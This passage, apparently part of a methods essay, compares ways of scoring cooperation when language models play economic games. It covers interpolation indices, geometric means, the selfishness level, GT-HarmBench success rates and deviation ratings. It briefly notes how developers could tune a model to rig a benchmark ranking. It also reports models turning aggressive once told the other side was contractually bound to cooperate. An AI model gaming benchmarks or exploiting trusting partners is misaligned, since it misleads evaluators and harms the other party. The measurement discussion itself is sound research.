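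Telling players the total or average of their group's choices raised collusion in market games by about 0.41 but had no effect in public goods games. Fiala and Suetens suggest that market groups had more room to improve because they often started below equilibrium. This explanation is speculative, since the market result disappeared when they left out studies designed to test feedback.

### Medians and trimmed means

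Computer scientists have argued about averages of normalised scores for decades, and some of their solutions apply here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text on training agents by reward, repeats the advice of Agarwal and colleagues (2021) to report the interquartile mean, which it defines as the average of the scores left after dropping the top and bottom quarters. Outliers affect it less than they affect the mean, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

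The six quantity-setting experiments above have a mean of −2.71, a median of about −1.4, and a mean of −1.75 without the highest and lowest scores. With four games, the interquartile mean equals the median, since both average the two middle scores. Under contracts, this average puts Claude third with 0.82, just ahead of GPT-5.2, but it leaves out Claude's −0.31 in the public goods game. Leaving that score out is reasonable if it was bad luck and a mistake if Claude really is easy to exploit in that game, and three repetitions per match-up are too few to tell which.

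*FLARE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating models that turn text into numerical representations, includes a rare empirical comparison of the median and the mean. The median gave the best rank correlation on 9 of 11 datasets. It averaged 0.70, compared with 0.52 for the mean, because a few abnormal scores distorted the mean. On one of the exceptions, the mean scored 0.62 and the median 0.43. Such a test requires an independent result for the summary to predict, which studies of cooperation rarely have.

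The choice of average also affects how developers could tune an agent to a benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses how many datasets a developer must target to put a model in first place. If models are ranked by their mean score, training helps on any dataset where it raises the score. If they are ranked by their median, it helps only on datasets where it lifts the score past the threshold for first place. With a mean of interpolation indices, the easiest targets are the games with small gaps. In game B above, gaining 0.1 points of payoff raises an agent's average by 0.5.

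### Other ways to put games on one scale

Like the interpolation index, the score in *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on research tasks, has hidden weights. It averages the percentage improvement over a baseline across seven tasks, so it weights each task's raw improvement by one over its baseline. Raising a score by 0.05 counts as 50 per cent if the baseline is 0.1 but as less than 6 per cent if it is 0.9.

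*TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data science, gives the best model on each task a 1 and the worst a 0, so the denominator is the gap between the best and worst models tested. Three models with accuracies of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902 would score 0, 0.5 and 1, the same as three models with accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

*Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) averages the models' ranks to avoid combining incompatible scales. Under this method, agents X and Y would tie because each ranks first in one game, although X earned almost four times as much. Adding a third agent could break the tie either way. X would have the better average rank if the third agent gained 5 in game A and −0.2 in game B, but Y would if it gained 1 in game A and 0 in game B.

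An older proposal is the geometric mean, which multiplies K scores together and takes the Kth root. *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), by Fleming and Wallace, recommends it for normalised measurements of computer speed. Suppose computer P runs two programs in 1 and 100 seconds, and computer Q runs them in 2 and 50. Q's times are 2 and 0.5 relative to P's, and P's are 0.5 and 2 relative to Q's. Both pairs average 1.25, so each computer seems 25% slower than the other. The geometric mean of either pair is 1. *Choosing the Right Mean* explains that the geometric mean gives the same relative result whichever computer is the reference. However, it doesn't reflect the difference in total running time, which is 101 seconds for P and only 52 for Q.

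Averages of interpolation indices have a similar problem, because they depend on which Nash equilibrium is used as the anchor. In the earlier stag hunt, with an optimum of 8, the anchor could be 4 (both hunt hares) or 5.33 (both randomise). Suppose one agent's group totals 6 in the stag hunt and the optimal 4 in the standard prisoner's dilemma, while another agent's group totals 8 and 2.8. With the lower anchor, the first agent averages 0.75 and the second 0.7. With the higher anchor, the first agent's average falls to 0.625, below the second's, which stays at 0.7.

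The geometric mean can't simply replace the arithmetic mean here. One index of 0 makes the result 0, one negative index usually makes it undefined, and two indices of −0.5 have a geometric mean of 0.5.

The geometric mean of the shortfalls, 1 − I, works better. Each shortfall is (O − W) / g, so the gaps cancel when we compare two agents, and their order doesn't depend on the Nash anchor or a game's units. It also works with negative scores. X has shortfalls of 0.2 and 2, and Y has 0.8 and 0.5, so both products are 0.4 and the agents tie. But one perfect game makes the geometric mean 0 however badly the agent did elsewhere, as would happen to both agents in the stag hunt example. A player's score above 1, such as Qwen-30B's in the public goods game, makes the shortfall negative.

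### Missing games and whole profiles

Agents don't always play the same games. In the study by Sinishaw and colleagues, only the smaller models played the harder team games, so averaging each model's scores over all the games it played would favour the two hosted models.

A regression with game effects can correct for this by treating each score as the sum of an agent effect, a game effect and noise. Suppose one agent scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three games, and another scores 0.8 and 0.4 in the first two and skips the third. The plain averages are 0.5 and 0.6, but the regression puts the second agent 0.1 behind the first, which is the gap in both games they shared.

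If every agent plays every game equally often, the regression gives the same differences as the plain means, so it leaves the 1/gap weights unchanged. It also assumes that one agent's lead over another is about the same in every game, but Claude led Qwen-30B by 0.45 in the trust game and trailed it by 1.86 in the public goods game.

With differences that large, it may be better not to reduce the scores to one number. A performance profile, the other summary that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends, plots the share of scores above each threshold. Under contracts, Qwen-30B scored above 0 in all four games and Claude in three, but Claude scored above 0.5 in three games and Qwen-30B in two. Their profiles cross, so which model looks better depends on the threshold.

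Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, turned this idea into a rule for comparing agents across thousands of simulated tasks. They divided an agent's score on each task by an estimate of the best obtainable score, which they took from the Nash equilibrium among their trained agents, so the Nash value is 1 on their scale rather than 0. They described each agent by 51 numbers, its normalised scores at every percentile from the lowest to the median. One agent counts as better than another only if its score is at least as high at every one of these percentiles and higher at one or more.

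Because the comparison stops at the median, an agent can't make up for widespread failure with excellent results in a minority of tasks. An average would allow that, and Stooke and colleagues object that it can hide failures even when every task has been sensibly normalised. However, the median rule leaves many pairs of agents unranked. For example, it can't rank Claude and Qwen-30B under contracts, because Qwen-30B has the higher worst score (0.36 against −0.31) and Claude has the higher median (0.82 against 0.60).

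## Measures that avoid the division

The alternatives to the interpolation index divide by something other than the gap between equilibrium and optimum, or don't divide at all. A good substitute would be defined when the gap is zero, stay within fixed limits, keep its value when an analyst rescales the payoffs, and remain meaningful when averaged across games. None of the measures below meets all four criteria, and some measure something different from the index.

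### Raw gains

The simplest option is to report the numerator, the raw gain W − N, alongside the gap. In the dilemma with the shrinking reward, where mutual cooperation pays each player 1 + e, a lone defection has a raw gain of −0.5 at every e, including zero. At e = 0.01 its index is −25. A reader who sees "−0.5, gap 0.02" can work out the −25 and also knows that the players lost half a point. Small gaps also no longer inflate the noise. With the mix of mutual and lone defections from earlier, 625 rounds are enough to estimate the raw gain with a standard error of 0.01, whatever the gap.

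The raw gain and the gap also give the distance to the optimum, O − W, which equals the gap minus the raw gain. In the collective-risk game, where a group that misses a shared target loses everything with probability p, Qwen3-235B's index rose from −1.8 at p = 0.6 to −0.1 at p = 0.9, even though its distance to the optimum grew from 11.2 units to 17.8. Its raw gain per player rose from −7.2 to −1.8, but the gap grew from 4 to 16. At p = 0.1, where the index is undefined, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's raw gain was −16.

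Raw gains have no fixed limits, and switching from dollars to cents multiplies them by 100. An average of raw gains across games, like the pooled ratio, makes sense only if all the payoffs are in the same currency.

### Scaling by the full range

Another option is to measure from the worst outcome instead of the equilibrium:

R = (W − worst W) / (O − worst W).

In the shrinking-reward dilemma at e = 0.01, the possible totals are 1.5 for a lone defection, 2 for mutual defection and 2.02 for mutual cooperation. These outcomes score 0, 0.5 / 0.52 = 0.96 and 1 respectively. As e falls to zero, the score for mutual defection rises to 1 and no score jumps. The trade-off is that the equilibrium no longer scores 0.

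It is closely related to the index. If q is the equilibrium's own score on the new scale, then

R = q + (1 − q) × I.

A score of 0.96 can therefore come from near-perfect cooperation in a game with a large gap, or from defection in a game like this one. Readers need q alongside the score to tell these cases apart. In the four games that Tewolde and colleagues used, the worst total is also the equilibrium total, so q is 0 and the group's full-range score equals its index. Switching measures would not change the weights in their averages.

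The full-range score has one slope throughout, so averaging before or after scoring gives the same result, unlike with the two-sided score. But both scores depend on outcomes that may never occur. If the dilemma had an extra outcome with a total of −98, a lone defection at e = 0.01 would score 0.995 instead of 0. The full-range score is still undefined in constant-sum games, because the range is also zero.

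### The same problem in approximation algorithms

Computer scientists had a similar debate about problems whose best solution takes too long to find. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Programs look for a good tour instead, and its quality is usually measured as the percentage by which it is longer than the shortest one. Zemel (1981), in *Measuring the Quality of Approximate Solutions to Zero-One Programming Problems*, pointed out difficulties with this percentage error, listed properties that a proper measure should have, and showed that suitable measures exist.

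Gutin, Vainshtein and Yeo summarise Zemel's properties in *Domination Analysis of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. The measure should be smaller for better solutions, zero for optimal ones, and the same for corresponding solutions of equivalent problems. Percentage error fails the last requirement. In their example with five cities, the 12 possible tours have lengths of 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 9, 11, 11, 12, 14 and 14, and a program finds the tour of length 7, an error of 75 per cent. If every road becomes 20 units longer, every tour becomes 100 units longer, because each uses five roads. The program's tour is still the fifth shortest, but its error is now 3 / 104, about 3 per cent.

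The differential ratio solves this by measuring from the worst solution, as the full-range score does. For costs, it is (worst − achieved) / (worst − best), which here is (14 − 7) / (14 − 4) = 0.7 before and after the change.

The differential ratio also gives the same score to corresponding solutions of complementary problems, such as vertex cover and independent set. A vertex cover is a set of points in a network that touches every link, and the points left over form an independent set, in which no two are linked. Suppose a network has 100 points, the smallest cover has 90 and a program finds one with 95. That cover is within 6 per cent of the best, but the corresponding independent set has 5 points, half the maximum of 10. The worst cover contains all 100 points and the worst independent set contains none, so the differential ratio is 0.5 for both.

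A measure needs at least three values to behave this way. *On an approximation measure founded on the links between optimization and polynomial approximation theory* proves that no ratio based on two values can respect such equivalences. For example, suppose the two values are the achieved and the optimal. Multiplying by 33 and subtracting 230 turns an achieved 7 and an optimal 10 into 1 and 100, and a similar change can turn any suboptimal pair into any other. A two-value measure that is unaffected by these changes must therefore give every suboptimal result the same score. Distinguishing between suboptimal results requires a third value, such as the worst outcome or the equilibrium.

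Researchers still use the differential ratio. *Optimizing alphabet reduction pairs of arrays* (2024) applies it to problems that assign values to variables to satisfy as many weighted constraints as possible. If each variable has two possible values and each constraint involves at most two variables, a known method guarantees a ratio of 2 − π/2, which means it gets at least about 43 per cent of the way from the worst solution to the best. In practice, the worst solution can be as hard to find as the best, although in a small game both are in the payoff table.

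Gutin and colleagues prefer the domination ratio, which is the share of all solutions that are no better than the one found, in the worst case over all problems of a given size. In the example, 8 of the 12 tours are no shorter than the program's, a share of 0.67. In the shrinking-reward dilemma, mutual defection scores 3/4 for any positive e, because three of the four outcomes are no better. But listing the defecting action twice under different names would raise the score to 8/9 without changing what the players can achieve.

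### The selfishness level

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask how much the payoffs would have to change before selfish players could settle on an optimum. They add α times the total welfare to each player's payoff and define the selfishness level as the smallest α at which an optimum becomes a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises.

In the standard dilemma, a player facing a cooperator gets 2 + 4α by cooperating and 3 + 3α by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 1, so the selfishness level is 1. At α = 1, each player's new payoff is twice their own original payoff plus the other player's, so players would have to care half as much about each other as about themselves.

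The selfishness level can also be found without solving for α. Apt and Schäfer define the appeal factor of a profitable deviation from the optimum as the deviator's gain divided by the group's loss. When there is only one optimum, the selfishness level is the largest appeal factor. In the standard dilemma, a defector gains 1 and the group loses 1, so the selfishness level is 1.

The selfishness level does not depend on the gap between the equilibrium and cooperative payoffs, because its calculation does not use the equilibrium payoff. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 1.5 while the other player gets 0. The selfishness level is 1 whether mutual defection gives each player 0.1 or 0.9, but the price of anarchy is 10 in the first case and 1.11 in the second. Apt and Schäfer prove more generally that for any positive selfishness level and any price of anarchy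 above 1, some game has both.

In the shrinking-reward dilemma, a defector gains 0.5 − e and the group loses 0.5 + 2e, which gives

selfishness level = (0.5 − e) / (0.5 + 2e).

The measure is 0.08 at e = 0.4, 0.57 at e = 0.1 and 0.94 at e = 0.01. It approaches 1 as e approaches zero, but drops to 0 when e is exactly zero, because mutual defection, already an equilibrium, is then also an optimum. The measure always has a value, but it jumps at e = 0, where the index breaks down.

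Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number or adding a constant leaves the level unchanged, but using different multipliers for different players can change it. Doubling player 1's payoffs in the standard dilemma makes player 1's lone defection an optimum, tied with mutual cooperation. The level falls from 1 to 1/3 because this new optimum, where player 1 exploits player 2, is easier to turn into an equilibrium than mutual cooperation.

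The selfishness level can be infinite. In matching pennies every outcome has the same total, so adding a share of it to each player's payoff doesn't change their incentives, and no pure equilibrium appears for any α. Apt and Schäfer also prove that the level is infinite in Cournot and Bertrand competition, so it can't be used for many of the markets where economists use the index. The earlier market, where the price is 200 minus total output, shows why. With two firms and no costs, each produces 50 at the joint optimum. If one firm produces h units more, it gains 50h − h² while joint profit falls by h², so the appeal factor is 50/h − 1, which grows without limit as h shrinks. If firms can only produce whole units, the selfishness level is 49, so it depends mainly on the smallest unit of output allowed.

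Like the invariant price of anarchy, the selfishness level describes a game, not how anyone played it. Apt and Schäfer suggest that it reflects players' willingness to cooperate. Apt and Schäfer's formulas give a level of 1 for both the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game of Tewolde and colleagues, and 0.5 for Tewolde and colleagues' traveler's dilemma. By this measure, as by the Friedman index, cooperation should be easiest in the traveler's dilemma and equally hard in the other two, but the language models did not behave that way when they met repeatedly.

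### Counting optimal outcomes

*GT-HarmBench* records only whether play reached the outcome with the highest welfare. Its scenarios are drawn from 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible harms from AI. GPT-5.1 identified the risks that involve several parties and wrote stories that turn them into two-player games. After filtering, 1,535 scenarios remained, including 490 prisoner's dilemmas, 379 games of chicken and 317 stag hunts. In chicken, each player wants to be aggressive while the other backs down, but mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both. In one prisoner's dilemma, two rival defence ministers decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment.

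Fifteen language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, read each story from both players' sides and recommended an action for each. A story counts as a success if the two recommendations together produce the highest total payoff. The models succeeded 61 per cent of the time overall. Their success rate was 47 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, 57 in the stag hunt, 77 in chicken, 80 in coordination games and 100 in games without conflict. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest overall rate, 87 per cent, and Qwen3 30B the lowest, 33 per cent.

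This measure works when the gap is zero, as in the games without conflict. It also depends little on the exact payoffs. In the four game types other than chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, any mismatch is worse for both players than some matched outcome, so the best outcomes depend only on how the players rank them. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation must also have a higher total payoff than a lone defection, and it does by a wide margin in all 490 scenarios.

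Chicken is less clear-cut, because mutual restraint is tied with a one-sided outcome in a third of the scenarios. The designers drew new payoffs 1,000 times while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes the same. The optimum in chicken changed in 67 per cent of draws, which lowered the average success rate across all games by 8 points, but no model moved more than two places in the model ranking. Each draw put both players on the same new scale, so the test does not cover payoffs in different units.

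The average is easy to interpret as a frequency, but it depends on how many scenarios each game has. Weighting the six game types equally would raise the overall rate from 61 to 68 per cent. Models with the same average can also have opposite strengths. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both succeed 63 per cent of the time, but GPT-5.2 scores 59 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma and 31 per cent in the stag hunt, while Gemini scores 18 per cent and 85 per cent.

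The main drawback of counting successes is that every failure counts the same. Suppose a game of chicken has a total payoff of 6 if both players hold back, 5 if only one does and −20 if neither does. One model reaches the optimum in 80 per cent of its games, and in the rest only one player holds back. Another reaches it in 90 per cent, but in the rest neither player holds back. The second model has the higher success rate but the lower average total payoff, 3.4 compared with 5.8.

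This happened in the benchmark's own experiments when the designers told six models that the other party had signed a binding contract to cooperate. The overall success rate rose by 3 points, but in chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent, because models often chose aggression once they expected the other side to give way.

The benchmark contains figures that could be used to weight the failures. Each scenario has eight payoffs between −10 and 10, with an average spread of about 11 points, and a severity rating from 1 to 10. However, GPT-5.1 supplied both, and nobody has independently validated the severity ratings. The main test also described the stakes only in words, so an interpolation index computed from the payoffs would grade the models on numbers they hadn't seen. When the designers added the payoffs to the stories, the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma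 and chicken dropped by 10.6 percentage points.

### Ranking agents without anchors

Some comparisons between agents need neither an equilibrium nor an optimum of the original game. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of agent as a game in which each user picks an agent and the payoffs are what those agents earn against each other.

The method looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a way of drawing combinations of agents at random such that no user could gain, on average, by committing in advance to one particular agent. Many such equilibria can exist. The algorithm selects one that makes the largest average gain from switching to any agent as small as possible, fixes that value, and repeats this for the remaining agents. An agent's rating is the average gain from switching to it. Ratings are never positive, and the best agents have ratings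 closest to zero.

If two users can each choose between an agent that always cooperates in the standard dilemma and one that always defects, both choose the defector in equilibrium and get 1 point each. Switching to the defector changes nothing, so its rating is 0. A user who switched to the cooperator would drop from 1 point to 0, so the cooperator's rating is −1.

Marris and colleagues prove that these ratings always exist, are unique, and don't change when a copy of an agent is added to the pool. An average payoff can change when a copy is added. A cooperator averages 1 point against one cooperator and one defector, but 1.33 against two cooperators and one defector. Ratings unaffected by copies are useful when a study includes closely related models, such as the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

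The ratings also stay the same if a player's payoff changes by an amount that depends only on the other players' choices, so they are unsuitable for measuring welfare. If each player in the dilemma loses 2 points whenever the other cooperates, mutual defection becomes the best outcome for the group, but the ratings are still 0 and −1.

Tewolde and colleagues report average ranks from deviation rating alongside their normalised payoffs. Under contracts, switching from mean payoff to deviation rating moves Claude from fifth of six to joint third and Qwen-30B from fourth to fifth. Deviation ratings can help a user choose an agent, but they can't show whether a mechanism made the group more cooperative, because the average rank of six models is always 3.5. Contracts leave that average unchanged while raising the models' mean index from 0.07 to 0.80.

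### The four tests compared

In the table, rescaling means multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number and adding a constant. Different multipliers for different players can change any of the first five measures.

| Measure | Defined at zero gap | Limits | Unchanged by rescaling | Average across games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation index | No | No general lower limit | Yes | Weights each point by 1/gap |
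| Raw gain with gap | Yes | None | Only by added constants | Meaningful in a common currency |
| Full-range score | Yes, unless all outcomes tie | 0 to 1 | Yes | Weights each point by 1/range |
| Selfishness level | Yes, but it can jump there | 0 to infinity | Yes | Describes the games, and one infinite level makes it infinite |
| Share of optimal outcomes | Yes, but it can jump there | 0 to 1 | Yes | A frequency that ignores the size of losses |
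| Rank by deviation rating | Yes | 1 to the number of agents | Yes | An average position within one pool of agents |

For most studies, the best choice is to keep the index and print the raw figures with it.

### A worked report

Claude's result in the public goods game with contracts is a useful test case, because its index of −0.31 looks alarming when printed alone. A full report of the result would contain these lines:

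- Claude's average payoff was 0.85 points, plus or minus 0.62. This answers how much Claude earned.
- The Nash anchor is 1 point, which each player gets if nobody contributes. It shows what Claude would have earned if everyone had acted selfishly without contracts.
- The cooperative anchor is 1.5 points, which each player gets if everyone contributes and no money changes hands. It shows what full cooperation would have been worth to Claude.
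- The gap is 0.5 points, which is how much Claude stood to gain from cooperation.
- The raw gain is −0.15 points, plus or minus 0.62. It answers whether Claude did better or worse than at the equilibrium, and by how much.
- The index is −0.31, plus or minus 1.25, on a scale that runs from −1 to 2 before contract payments. It expresses Claude's gain or loss as a share of the gap.
- The index for all six models together is 0.88, which answers how much of the possible gain the whole population captured.

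Both anchors come from the payoff table, so all the uncertainty is in Claude's earnings, and dividing by a gap of 0.5 doubles it. The range one margin either side of the index runs from −1.56 to 0.94. The data are therefore consistent with Claude losing more than 1.5 points on this scale or capturing nearly the full gain from cooperation. If the gap had been zero, the analyst would leave both index lines blank and print the rest as usual.
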